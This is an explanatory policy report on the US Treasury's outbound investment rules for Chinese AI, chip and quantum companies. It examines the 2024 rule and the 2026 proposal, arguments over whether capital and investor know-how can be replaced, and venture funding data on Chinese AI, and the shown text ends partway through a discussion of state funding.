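# Does the US Treasury's outbound investment program slow Chinese AI development?

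## What the Treasury program restricts and how it could slow Chinese AI

The US Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program, or Outbound program, regulates American investment in Chinese technology companies. Since January 2, 2025, it has banned some investments in Chinese companies that work on artificial intelligence, semiconductors or quantum technology, and has required Americans to report others. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed expanding the program to ban most direct investment in Chinese AI developers of any size.

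People disagree about whether such a rule can slow Chinese AI. Critics argue that China has ample capital and that labs such as DeepSeek don't need American money. Defenders argue that the money matters less than the advice, contacts and reputation that often come with venture capital, which is money invested in young private companies in return for shares. Passive investment, such as buying a few listed shares, brings only cash. The rule treats venture capital and passive investment very differently, so the argument depends partly on the rule's details.

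### From executive order to proposed rule

The United States reviews some foreign investment coming into the country through an interagency committee, CFIUS. It had no general equivalent for money going out. Some members of Congress have wanted one since about 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). But after pressure from business, lawmakers weakened or dropped the outbound provisions of a 2018 investment law and tightened export controls instead.

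President Joe Biden then issued Executive Order 14105 on August 9, 2023. He declared a national emergency over the advance of sensitive technology in "countries of concern", named China (including Hong Kong and Macau) as the only such country, and chose three sectors: semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and AI. The Treasury sought public comment on the regulations in August 2023 and again on a full draft in June 2024. It issued the final rule on October 28, 2024, and the rule took effect on January 2, 2025.

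Congress gave the program a statutory basis on December 18, 2025, by enacting the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) as part of the annual defense authorization law. The act added Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries of concern, and Venezuela for as long as the Maduro regime lasted. It also added two sectors, high-performance computing and hypersonic systems, and its provisions run for seven years. None of this took effect immediately, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025), because the Treasury first had to write new regulations. Congress gave it 450 days to do so.

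The Treasury may have little money to enforce the program. The law authorizes up to $150 million, but Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) puts the Treasury's budget request at less than $10 million, with authority to hire seven people.

The Treasury published its proposed regulations on October 22, 2026. Until it finishes them, the rule of January 2025 continues to apply.

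### Who and what the current rule covers

The duties fall mainly on American investors. The U.S. Treasury Department's (2024) rule binds every "US person", a term that covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organized under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. An American parent company must also take all reasonable steps to keep the foreign companies it controls out of prohibited deals. An American in a senior post at a foreign fund may not approve a deal that would be illegal for an American fund, but may step aside and let colleagues decide.

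The other party to the deal must be a Chinese company engaged in an activity on the rule's list, such as developing certain AI systems or making advanced chips. A company counts as Chinese if it is headquartered or incorporated in China or has its principal place of business there, if the Chinese state controls it, or if Chinese persons own at least half of it. Some holding companies elsewhere also count if such Chinese businesses account for more than half of their revenue, profit or spending.

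The rule covers purchases of shares and of debt that can convert into shares, loans that give the lender part of the profits or a right to appoint directors, new operations in China, joint ventures, and stakes in foreign funds that the investor knows will probably invest in the three sectors. It does not cover ordinary bank loans or shares that an American already held when the rule began, although buying more shares in a later funding round can be covered.

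US persons may not make prohibited transactions. They may make notifiable ones, but must report them to the Treasury within 30 days of completion. Because the report is due after completion, it doesn't delay the deal, and unlike CFIUS, the Treasury does not review deals one by one. Investors must work out which kind of deal they have, and the Treasury can hold them responsible for facts that a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have turned up. AGORA's *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* (2024), a copy of the rule in an online archive of AI laws, sets the civil fine at $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Willful violators face up to 20 years in prison, and the Treasury can force an investor to sell.

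The exceptions are large. Americans may still buy:

- any publicly traded security, on any exchange in the world;
- shares in registered index funds, mutual funds and exchange-traded funds, whatever those funds hold;
- a stake of up to $2 million as a limited partner (an investor who puts in money but does not run the fund) in a venture capital or private equity fund, or a larger one if the fund promises by contract not to use the money for covered deals.

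All three exceptions lapse if the investor gets rights, such as a board seat, that go beyond the standard protections of a minority shareholder. The rule also exempts shares that employees receive as pay and deals under binding commitments made before January 2, 2025. The Treasury can exempt other deals it finds to be in the national interest.

The Treasury deliberately targeted investments that "present a likelihood of conveying both capital and intangible benefits", a phrase the Congressional Research Service quotes in its report. The Service also asks whether the exceptions for passive investment might still help Chinese companies build technology with military uses. That concern is fair if the money itself is what helps these companies, but minor if they benefit mainly from investors' know-how.

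### The tests for AI

The rule defines an AI system very broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, and any software or hardware that runs on one. Nearly all of the limits on which systems the rule covers therefore come from two further tests: what the system is for, and how much computing went into its training. That computing is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic.

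| Test | Notifiable | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Designed for such a use among others | Designed only for such a use, or the developer intends it for one |
| Other sensitive uses | Developer intends it for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | No separate ban |
| Training compute | More than 10²³ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
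| Training compute, mostly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations | More than 10²⁴ operations |
| Developer is on a US restricted list, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List | No separate tier | Any system that would otherwise be notifiable |

Suppose a Chinese company trains a general-purpose chatbot with 3 × 10²⁴ operations and sells it to consumers. An American venture fund can buy a fifth of the company and join its board if the fund files a report. If the company's next model takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the fund cannot invest in the company's next funding round. The program does not restrict investment in a start-up whose only model took less than 10²³ operations and that plans no sensitive use. It also does not restrict investment in a company that builds an application on somebody else's model without substantially modifying that model.

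The current rule bans new private investment in developers of the largest AI models. For models trained with less computing power, down to a hundredth of the ban's threshold, it only requires investors to notify the Treasury. Whether the ban covers a particular lab depends on how much computing power the lab used to train its models, which outsiders often have to estimate.

### What the 2026 proposal would change

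The proposal would remove that number. It would replace both the compute thresholds and the end-use tests with a ban on investment in any covered company that develops a "super intelligence system", or SI system. As Wiseman and Tang (2026) explained for the Associated Press in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, "super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's favored term for AI. It does not refer here to machines that surpass people. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the change to the speed at which AI is advancing, which had made it hard to identify advanced models with any single benchmark. The research firm reads the new definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones.

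The proposal would change little for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, since the ban on investment already covers them. It would extend the ban to companies between 10²³ and 10²⁵, where investors now only have to report, and to small developers with harmless products, where investors now have no duty at all. If the leading labs are the ones that matter, the proposal adds less than one would expect from its breadth, but it could add a good deal if the next leading lab is now a start-up with twenty employees and a modest model.

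The proposal would also widen two definitions. The current rule generally does not cover a company outside China that private Chinese persons influence but own less than half of. The proposal would cover any company under the "control or direction" of a Chinese person, whether through shares, a contract or something else. A company's "principal place of business" is currently the place from which its managers direct it, but under the proposal it could also be the place where the company does most of its work. A start-up with its head office in Singapore and its engineers in Beijing would then count as Chinese. Rhodium Group interprets this change as a response to the case of the AI start-up Manus.

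Other changes affect AI less directly. The ban would extend to high-bandwidth memory and some optical components that AI data centers use. Notifiable deals would be prohibited if the target is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (the 1260H list). American executives at foreign companies would have to report notifiable deals they knowingly direct. The Treasury also added biotechnology, which Congress had not listed.

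Lawyers disagree about how much the proposed rule would change. The law firm Wiley's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) describes "modest changes" to the technologies and countries in scope, while WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) calls the proposal significantly more restrictive on AI. WilmerHale's description is more accurate on AI. But the proposal would keep most of the major exceptions. Wiseman and Tang report that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases.

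The proposal is not retroactive. Comments close on December 7, 2026, and the COINS Act requires a final rule by March 13, 2027. The U.S. Treasury Department's program page still lists the 2024 regulations as the final rule and the proposal as open for comment.

### The official aim and the broader question

The U.S. Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, the 2024 rule with its explanatory preamble, ties the restrictions to military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities in countries of concern. This stated purpose is narrower than slowing Chinese AI. Investors must notify the Treasury of a deal if the technology may contribute to a threat to U.S. national security, and the deal is prohibited if that threat is particularly acute.

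The program can stop Americans from helping Chinese AI companies without slowing those companies down. For example, if an American fund gave up its stake in a maker of surveillance software and a Chinese fund took it over on the same terms, the software would take no longer to develop. Ending American help may still be worthwhile for its own sake.

The two aims have become closer, though. Treasury already argued in the 2024 preamble that civilian AI is a military matter when a government can compel private companies to share technology with its army. A flat ban on investment in AI developers, whoever their customers are, extends that argument and is close to a policy against the Chinese AI industry as a whole. *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent speaking in similarly general terms of stopping adversaries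 "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies".

Export controls on advanced chips restrict hardware that Chinese labs struggle to obtain elsewhere, regardless of who funds them. The outbound program restricts US investors, so a lab can still raise money from others and spend it on whatever hardware it can get.

### Four conditions for a slowdown

For the program to slow Chinese AI, a chain of events has to hold together.

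1. The rule stops investment that would otherwise have happened. It has no effect on a fund that had already given up on China, or on a lab that never wanted outside investors.
2. The money is not replaced. Chinese private investors, the Chinese state and investors from third countries could all step in, and replacement can be partial, late or on worse terms.
3. The intangible benefits are not replaced. The 2024 preamble lists these as standing and prominence, help with management, access to networks of investors and talent, access to markets, and easier fundraising later on.
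4. The loss affects what Chinese labs can build. A lab that cannot buy enough chips may have cash left over, and losing an investor then costs it little. A lab that has to cut a training run or cannot hire the researchers it wants does lose ground.

A slowdown requires only that Chinese companies fail to replace either the American money or the intangible benefits that come with it. A company might raise the same sum in Shenzhen within a month and still miss an introduction to its first foreign customers. The other two conditions must both hold. If American investors had already left for their own reasons, or if something other than funding and know-how limits the pace of Chinese labs, the program cannot be what slows them.

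## Economic arguments and expert assessments: replaceable money and American know-how

Critics of the Outbound program usually start from the fungibility of capital, the idea that one investor's money is as useful as another's. If a Chinese lab can replace the dollars that an American fund withdraws, the ban changes who owns the lab but not how much it can spend.

### The fungibility argument

The argument has four steps:

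1. A lab needs money for chips, electricity and salaries.
2. These cost the same whoever pays for them.
3. A lab that looks good enough to attract an American fund will usually attract other investors too, and the American fund's exit leaves room for them.
4. The lab therefore loses only the money that nobody else supplies, plus whatever it gives up to get the rest.

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese AI company wants to raise $100 million, including $20 million from an American fund. The rule blocks the American investment. Other investors replace 90% of the missing money, or $18 million, leaving the company $2 million short. The shortfall is the size of the round times the American share times the fraction that nobody replaces ($100 million × 0.2 × 0.1 = $2 million).

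A company can easily absorb a 2% shortfall. But the size of the shortfall depends on the replacement rate, and the 90% used here is hypothetical. At 50%, the company would be $10 million short. Replacement money can also cost more. Suppose the original investors valued the company at $500 million, so that $100 million bought a fifth of it. If the remaining investors value it at $400 million, the founders must give up 24.5% of the company to raise $98 million, which is worse for them but barely affects the research budget.

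The arithmetic covers only the American fund's money. One of its partners might also have joined the board, advised on selling software abroad and introduced engineers the company wanted to hire. The fund's reputation could also change the sum raised. Suppose investors had promised $20 million of the other $80 million only because a well-known American fund had examined the company and approved. If they also withdrew and nobody replaced them, the company would be $22 million short instead of $2 million.

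But replacement investors also offer help. A fund in Shenzhen may know more of the Chinese banks, hospitals and city governments that buy AI than a fund in California. Losing American help would slow a Chinese AI company only if that help was better than what the new investors offer.

### The reply: money that carries know-how

In the preamble to the 2024 rule, the Treasury described American investments as "often more valuable than their capital alone" because of the intangible benefits that come with them. Its defense of the program therefore doesn't depend on China being short of cash.

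Emily Kilcrease (2024) made the same case in more detail in *Outbound Investment Controls in a U.S. Economic Security Strategy*. Kilcrease, a former US trade official, works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, but was giving her personal views to a commission that advises Congress on China. She said China has ample capital from domestic and foreign sources, so limits on broad flows of money are unlikely to have much effect. She wanted controls on "smart money", meaning investment that brings management skill and other non-technical know-how.

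Here a supporter of the controls concedes the critics' point about money. The case for a slowdown then depends almost entirely on know-how.

Kilcrease's main example is a chip factory. Its operators need technology, which export controls can restrict, but they also need to manage complicated supply chains, keep skilled workers and compete in a harsh market. American companies are good at these things, which export controls aren't designed to cover. The example is convincing for chip factories, but an AI lab is a different kind of business. For AI, Kilcrease relies on research from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which found that early venture investments can bring coaching, name recognition and contacts.

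If these benefits matter most to young companies, the current rule's ban seems poorly targeted, because companies rarely train models above its general threshold of 10²⁵ operations before they have raised a lot of money. As of April 2024, the research group Epoch AI knew of no Chinese model above 10²⁵ operations and only five above 10²⁴, according to Barath Harithas's *Anatomy of a Technology Blockade* (2024), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. A ban at 10²⁵ would have covered none of the developers then known. The 2026 proposal fits the know-how argument better, because it would also ban investment in small developers.

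The program also regulates deals rather than advice. When the Treasury drafted the 2024 rule, one commenter objected that it would in practice control access to expertise and professional networks, which the commenter said the underlying emergency-powers law did not allow. The Treasury answered that giving a Chinese company such access is not a covered transaction. The program therefore doesn't prevent an American who owns no part of a Chinese lab from advising it for a fee.

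Sarah Bauerle Danzman (2024), a political economist at Indiana University, had warned the same commission about this kind of gap. In China, she argued, investors often exercise influence informally, so a rule that looks at formal shareholder rights can miss it. Investors could also move into venture loans, consulting or joint research with universities. She proposed a test for intangible benefits that would cover a deal if any one of these conditions held:

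- the American investor takes part in the company's substantive decisions;
- the investor carries out certain listed activities for the company, such as providing management expertise;
- the investor's stake exceeds a set threshold for control;
- the investor gets certain management or governance rights short of control.

Her test would have matched the Treasury's stated aim more closely than the final rule's list of deal types, but it still requires an investment, so it would not cover a pure consultant. Defenders can fairly reply that consultants have less reason to help, because they get the same fee whether or not the company succeeds, while a fund that owns a fifth of the company earns more if it does.

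### Can Chinese companies replace the know-how?

Harithas wrote that the program's effectiveness depends on two assumptions, that losing American capital will hurt Chinese technology companies and that nobody else can supply the know-how that comes with it. He doubted both. American venture investment in China had already fallen steeply by 2022, and nobody had properly estimated how much of it Chinese and other foreign investors would replace. Over the previous decade, Chinese companies had also learned a great deal about growing technology businesses. He thought China "may well have enough industry veterans" to coach the next generation.

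Ali Ahmadi, who studies sanctions at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, disagreed with that last point in *US Outbound Investment Screening Programme Targeting Investments in Chinese Tech Companies* (2023). He thought Chinese venture funds lacked the long experience of American ones in management and in scaling up technology, and noted that some American firms had even started or supported training programs for Chinese start-ups. But he expected no major effect on Chinese technology, because the proposed rules were narrow, American investors were already leaving, and most investment deals in Chinese AI had involved no Americans.

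Neither author measured the skill of Chinese investors, so their disagreement is unresolved. Harithas's view seems more plausible for AI in 2026, since founders and early employees of successful Chinese technology companies have had several more years to become investors and advisers. It is less plausible for a start-up that wants to sell abroad, where Chinese investors would find it harder to match an American investor's contacts and reputation.

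Zachary Arnold, then at CSET, testified in *U.S. Investment in China's Capital Markets and Military-Industrial Complex* (2021) that capital, "particularly American capital", was not a limiting factor for China's technology industry. The industry depended more on foreign expertise, he said. He expected the Chinese government to replace the lost capital if American restrictions ever seriously threatened a strategic company.

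This only partly supports the know-how argument, because much of the expertise Arnold described travels with workers, either engineers whom Chinese chip companies recruit from Taiwan or Chinese researchers who return after studying or working in the United States. An investment ban doesn't stop either group from moving. Arnold also said that expertise often crosses borders with investment, and that restrictions aimed at such flows would have a better chance of working than ones aimed at money. But he saw signs that China's AI sector needed foreign expertise less than its chip sector did.

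His judgment about capital is out of date in one respect. In 2021 he described the most advanced models as costing millions of dollars in energy and computing time. Leading models now cost far more, so labs are more likely to run short of money.

### Investors from other countries

A fund in Tokyo, London or Abu Dhabi can generally take an American fund's place. Arnold saw evidence in 2021 that companies in Europe and East Asia were not very receptive to American calls to cut ties with China. Ahmadi thought the program would have little relevance for foreign investors, even those with some American capital.

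This objection is stronger than the one about Chinese money, because an established foreign fund could also replace some of the intangible benefits. It might offer a board member with international experience and introductions to customers outside China.

Bauerle Danzman presented data that point the other way. In her figures, which leave out newly built facilities, Americans supplied more than half of all foreign investment in China and an even larger share in sensitive technologies. Their lead had not shrunk as Washington threatened restrictions, though one might have expected it to if other foreign investors had been eager to take over. But the sums in sensitive technologies were small, and the comparison leaves out Chinese investors. Her data make it doubtful that other foreign funds would fully replace American money, though they don't show that Chinese companies would go without funding.

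Washington can try to narrow this gap by persuading allies to adopt similar rules, which Harithas and Kilcrease both recommended. Bauerle Danzman reported that the G7 countries endorsed targeted outbound measures in 2023 and that the European Commission set out a process for considering them in January 2024. Rhodium Group expects the 2026 proposal to increase American pressure on trading partners, partly because American companies complain when foreign rivals can make investments that they can't. Until those partners act, a wider American ban leaves more deals open to their investors.

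### Too narrow, or unnecessary?

Derek Scissors (2024) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, criticized the program for doing too little in *Funding Your Opponent's Technology Is Not Competing*. He predicted that the executive order would "likely accomplish almost nothing". His main complaint was that it left out stocks and bonds. By his account, Americans held about $910 billion of Chinese and Hong Kong securities at the end of 2022, several times their recorded direct investment there. He wanted Congress to ban all American investment in three to six critical sectors and require much better disclosure of the rest.

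Scissors accepts that a dollar of direct investment is worth more to China than a dollar spent on shares, because it is more likely to bring technology with it. But he points out that money can move between sectors once it is in China. Fungibility then becomes an argument for a wider ban, because American money that pays for something harmless may free Chinese money for AI.

But plenty of other money is available. Bauerle Danzman put the value of stock markets outside the United States at roughly $62.8 trillion. The American holdings that worry Scissors equal about 1.4% of that. If Americans sold their shares, other investors could buy them, perhaps at a lower price, and the companies would carry on. She concluded that banning passive investment might be "symbolically satisfying" but was the measure least likely to reduce China's ability to develop technology. Her argument is better on whether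 a ban would slow China down, though Scissors has a stronger case if the aim is simply to stop Americans from funding Chinese technology.

Other critics saw no need for a new program. William Reinsch argued in CSIS's *Controlling Investment* (2021) that the government should control technology rather than money. He noted that Congress had made that choice in 2018, and that under export controls an American company could build a factory abroad but needed a license to send controlled technology there. Inu Manak made a similar argument for the Council on Foreign Relations in *Outbound Investment Screening Would Be a Mistake* (2022). She doubted that a new system would catch security problems that export controls could not, and warned that it would give investors from other countries an advantage.

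Kilcrease's chip-factory example partly answers this, since no export license covers advice on running a business. Manak was criticizing a bill to let a new committee review and block American investments in a broad range of industries, including medical supplies. The Treasury's program is narrower and has no such review, so her objections to vague scope and bureaucracy apply only weakly to it, but her point about foreign competitors applies fully.

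### What these judgments can establish

All of these assessments predate the program, so they are predictions. Reinsch wrote before there was a proposal, Arnold mainly discussed shares listed in mainland China, Ahmadi worked from the Treasury's first outline, and Harithas read the full draft of June 2024. None includes an estimate of how many months or how much computing power a Chinese lab would lose.

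The experts also share some evidence. Kilcrease and Ahmadi both drew on research from CSET, where Arnold worked. Kilcrease and Bauerle Danzman had co-written the Atlantic Council report *Sand in the Silicon* (2022), so their agreement on targeting know-how isn't independent support for it.

Experts can still explain how a rule might work and find its loopholes. Their agreement is some evidence when they want different policies, and Kilcrease and Arnold agree that China isn't short of capital, even though Kilcrease favors controls much more strongly. But establishing the replacement rate, or what an American board member adds to a Chinese lab, would take data on actual companies. Kilcrease recommended that Congress require an independent evaluation of any new program.

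### Reactions to the 2026 proposal

The proposal of October 2026 has revived the claim that money matters in itself. Craig Singleton, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up militarily useful technology "just as surely as technology transfer can". His claim goes further than Kilcrease's, but he made it in a brief comment and gave no estimate of the effect. He also said the rule would signal to markets that Washington is watching where American capital goes. That could discourage investors even from deals that remain legal.

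Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, expected the changes to put "more teeth" into enforcement. Stricter enforcement would help the rule stop American deals, but it would not prevent other investors from supplying the money instead.

Chinese reactions are hard to use as evidence of the rule's effect. People's Daily Online's *Proposed US investment curbs slammed* (2026) cites market watchers and business leaders who say the restrictions will not weaken China's market. It also reports that the Chinese commerce ministry strongly opposed the restrictions and warned of possible countermeasures. Chinese state media would have reason to play down any damage, and the ministry could object to a harmless rule on principle.

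### Notifications as a source of information

The program could be useful even if it doesn't directly slow Chinese AI development, because the government learns from the reports that investors file on notifiable deals. Harithas called this the "radar effect". Officials could use the reports to spot Chinese technologies they had missed, improve export controls and identify risky Chinese investments in the United States. The program might eventually slow Chinese AI indirectly, through better export controls.

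The government lacks this information. Kilcrease testified that existing data contain little about what technology a Chinese company has, and that China's crackdown on Western due-diligence firms had made it harder to find out. Bauerle Danzman noted that a leading commercial database misses any deal that doesn't appear in a filing, news article or press release.

Scissors called it absurd to invest in China to learn about Chinese innovation. He argued that private investors don't invest for that purpose, and that forcing them to share what they learned would provoke Beijing. This is a good reason not to permit a harmful deal just to get a report on it, but it doesn't count against requiring reports on deals that the government would allow anyway, and Scissors himself wanted more disclosure.

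The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the October proposal, counts only about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, or roughly five a month for chips and AI together. Reinsch had feared that nervous investors would overload the government with reports on harmless deals. That hasn't happened, perhaps because the Treasury wrote more specific tests than he expected. He also predicted that cautious investors would hold back from investing, which would keep the number of reports down.

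Some investors fail to report their investments. According to Wiseman and Tang, the Treasury fined an American company $200,000 in July 2026 because nobody had reported a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company.

The Treasury would also lose much of this information under the proposed ban, because a Chinese or Japanese fund that replaced an American one would not have to report to the US government.

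## Investment data: what happened as American money left

Most American venture investors had left China before the outbound investment program began. Their departure gives a rough idea of how Chinese AI companies manage without them, but it is little evidence of the program's effect, because the program could have contributed to the departure only if investors expected it.

### American investors in Chinese AI, 2015 to 2021

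In a 2023 study, CSET used Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up funding, to count American deals in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. It found 167 American investors, who took part in 401 of 2,299 deals, or 17%. Those deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, which was 37% of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised.

The $40.2 billion is the total raised in every round that an American investor joined, including money from other investors. If an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round, the whole $100 million counts. CSET did not know how much the Americans invested, so their share of the recorded money was at most 37% and could be far lower.

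Other sources fill this gap by assuming how much each country's investors paid, which lets them calculate national totals. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, for example, divides each shared deal equally among the investors' countries, so a $100 million round with American and Chinese investors counts as $50 million from each country.

CSET's totals imply that rounds with an American investor averaged about $100 million and the rest about $37 million. The totals don't show whether the Americans' reputation drew in other investors, as defenders of the rule would expect, or whether Americans picked companies that were going to raise a lot anyway.

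The timing of the deals supports the defenders' case more. Americans made 91% of their investments at venture stages, such as angel and seed rounds, when young companies have the most use for coaching and contacts. But Chinese investors were already the only investors in about three-quarters of all deals, or 92% of the deals with no American participant.

### The fall before the rule

Rhodium Group's *Big Strides in a Small Yard*, published the week of Biden's executive order in August 2023, reported that US venture capital investment in China fell 91%, from $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.27 billion in 2022. This decline came before the order. A few very large rounds inflated the 2018 figure, so the underlying decline was probably smaller.

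Much of the withdrawal happened in a single year. Park, in *Last Year, US Venture Investment in China Plummeted to One-Quarter*, reported a Rhodium estimate that US venture investment in China fell from $17.4 billion in 2018 to less than $4 billion in 2019. Rhodium later revised the peak figure.

The decline continued in 2023, when S&P Global (2024) counted 116 funding rounds with US venture investors in mainland China, down from 216 in 2022. The value of those rounds fell from $8.26 billion to $3.93 billion. The $8.26 billion for 2022 is more than six times Rhodium's figure, presumably in large part because S&P Global counts all the money raised in those rounds, including money from non-US investors. Such series are useful for tracking trends, but subtracting one from another makes no sense.

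Analysts have offered several explanations for the decline:

- **A global slump in venture capital.** InvestmentNews' *US venture capitalists gain greater access to China* (2023) gives figures from PitchBook, another commercial database. Rounds with US participants fell 51% worldwide between the second quarters of 2022 and 2023, but 92% in China, from $2.4 billion to about $200 million. Had China merely followed the world, the total would have been about $1.2 billion. The slump can therefore explain a little over half of that year's fall.
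- **China's own policies and economy.** Beijing's crackdown on its technology companies limited what investors could hope to earn. Bauerle Danzman's *Statement for the Record before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024) shows that announced foreign investment in new Chinese facilities, from all countries, fell from about $120 billion in 2018 to under $20 billion in 2022. American rules can't explain why Europeans and Japanese stopped building there. Chinese investors pulled back too: Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024) reported a drop in investment from domestic yuan funds as well as foreign ones.
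- **Political tension.** The big drop of 2019 came before the crackdown, which began in late 2020, and during the trade war. Rhodium Group also found that the Americans who stayed were avoiding semiconductors and quantum computing and mostly backing biotechnology and consumer companies. A general loss of faith in China would have hurt those sectors as well.
- **Anticipation of the rule.** According to InvestmentNews, the prospect of legislation had made many firms pull back long before August 2023. Rhodium Group noted that large venture firms with reputations to protect had stopped making new investments in China, and that some had split off their Chinese operations.

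The evidence for political tension as a cause is good, since tension explains both the timing of the first drop and the sectors that Americans avoided. The effect of anticipating the rule is harder to isolate, because a fund that feared a future ban would also have worried about export controls and angry congressional hearings. After 2021, the other causes became much more important. PitchBook's analysts blamed the 2024 decline on both China's weak economy and tension with Washington, according to Fortune (2025).

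### Funding since January 2025

By the time the rule took effect, US investors were already putting little money into Chinese technology start-ups. These start-ups raised $6.9 billion in the first quarter of 2025, 45% less than a year earlier, according to figures from the data company Dealroom cited in China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens* (2025). US investors accounted for under 2% of that, or less than $140 million across all technology sectors.

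The best annual series for AI comes from two PitchBook analysts, Tng and George (2026), in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market*.

| Year | Venture capital raised by Chinese AI companies | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $17.9 billion | 1,085 |
| 2019 | $10.6 billion | 962 |
| 2020 | $16.5 billion | 958 |
| 2021 | $23.3 billion | 1,408 |
| 2022 | $12.1 billion | 1,170 |
| 2023 | $7.8 billion | 1,019 |
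| 2024 | $11.0 billion | 917 |
| 2025 | $10.5 billion | 1,013 |
| 2026, to April 12 | $9.1 billion | 286 |

The total dipped slightly from 2024 to 2025, the rule's first year. The dip means nothing, because PitchBook defines AI so broadly that the 2024 total includes $1.5 billion for Avatr, an electric car maker. The 2025 total includes a $700 million round for DeepSeek that may not have happened. *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that the company took its first outside investment in 2026.

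Funding for Chinese AI start-ups then rose to more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, up 185% on a year earlier, according to the Beijing research firm Zero2IPO (cited in OODA Loop, 2026). Zero2IPO's total for all Chinese venture capital and private equity rose only about 15%, so investment outside AI must have fallen by roughly a quarter. Investors in China were moving money into AI from other industries, which is one way to replace lost American funding.

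Foreign investors also came back. Rounds with at least one non-Chinese investor made up 3.7% of AI funding in 2023, 7.1% in 2025 and 21.6% in early 2026, according to Tng and George. The last figure covers only about eight deals, and one very large round could account for it. Still, foreign participation grew after the American rule began, which fits the critics' argument that investors from other countries can replace American ones. Some of these investors may be American, since PitchBook doesn't separate Americans from other foreigners.

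PitchBook's figures on foreign participation also conflict with CSET's. Tng and George put the peak share of rounds with foreign participants at 9% to 10% between 2018 and 2021, while CSET, counting only American investors, found that they took part in rounds worth 37% of funding from 2015 to 2021. The two databases may use different definitions of an AI company, or may differ in whether they classify the Chinese arm of a California firm as foreign. If PitchBook's figures are more accurate, American investors never mattered as much as CSET's suggest.

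Chinese AI companies may still have less money than they would like. According to the OECD, they received $13.9 billion in venture capital in 2025, compared with $194 billion for American AI companies. Worldwide AI funding had returned to its 2021 level by then, but PitchBook's total for China was less than half its 2021 peak.

But these totals cover only venture capital. They leave out what Alibaba or Tencent spends on its own models and what companies raise on stock markets. Four Chinese AI and chip companies raised a combined $2.4 billion by listing in Hong Kong within eight days in January 2026. The OECD estimates that Chinese venture investors put $17.2 billion into AI companies around the world in 2025, more than Chinese AI companies received from venture investors worldwide. The comparison is rough because the OECD could not identify the investors' country for some deals, but it fits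 the view that China as a whole has money to invest.

Younger companies have had a harder time raising money. Early-stage rounds, the first big ones after seed funding, brought in $10.4 billion in 2021 but only $3.3 billion in 2025. *China is turning away from a private-led system*, an opinion article in Science|Business, links the slower arrival of new Chinese technology giants to the loss of foreign investors, who had given the first generation valuable advice on growing. It also blames Beijing's insistence, since about 2020, on Chinese ownership of strategic companies.

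### What the notifications leave out

The Treasury has received roughly 100 notifications, which show that some Americans kept investing. The department says they came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs. The notifications arrived at about the same monthly rate as the American AI deals in CSET's data.

The match is a coincidence. The notifications include chip deals and leave out investments in AI companies that fall below the rule's thresholds, and CSET's figure covers a period before reporting was required.

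More importantly, the count includes only deals that went ahead. Suppose American funds would have made 150 reportable investments without the rule, but the trouble of checking each company's computing power deterred 50. The Treasury would receive 100 notifications, the same number as if funds had wanted to make only 100 investments and the rule had deterred none. Prohibited deals, which the rule is meant to stop, should not appear in the count in either case.

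The Treasury also says it has been monitoring unreported or potentially prohibited investments, but it doesn't say how many it found. Even a full list of violations wouldn't include American investors who stopped looking for deals in China.

### Can state money replace private money?

If private investors leave, the Chinese state is the obvious replacement. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to Tng and George. These investors are especially active in semiconductors.

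*Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022) studied how Chinese venture funds reacted to the tariffs the United States imposed in 2018 and 2019. It compared the change in manufacturing industries that the tariffs hit hard with the change in those they hit less, a method called difference-in-differences.

For example, suppose a fund's chance of investing in a given quarter falls from 4% to 2% in the hard-hit industries and from 4% to 3.5% in the others. The hard-hit industries would probably have had the same half-point drop without the tariffs, so the tariffs account for the remaining 1.5 percentage points. The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tariffs. Chen and colleagues checked the quarters before the tariffs and found no sign that the groups were already diverging.

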